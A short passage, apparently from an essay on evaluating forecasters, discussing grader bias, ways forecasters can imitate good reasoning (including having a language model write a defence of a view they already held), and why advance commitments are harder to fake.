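That judgement is about the reasons, so it doesn't depend on the forecasters' records. But graders can be biased too, and can easily see careful thinking in an argument when they already accept its conclusion. They could reduce this bias by having the final probability removed from each explanation before they read it, though the arguments will often reveal the writer's view.

Forecasters can imitate the signs of good reasoning. They can list objections without letting any affect their estimate, get a language model to write a thoughtful defence of whatever they already believed, or move the estimate by half a point every week to look responsive. An advance commitment, such as a promise to halve an estimate if some milestone hasn't been reached by 2029, is harder to fake because readers in 2030 can check whether the forecaster kept it.
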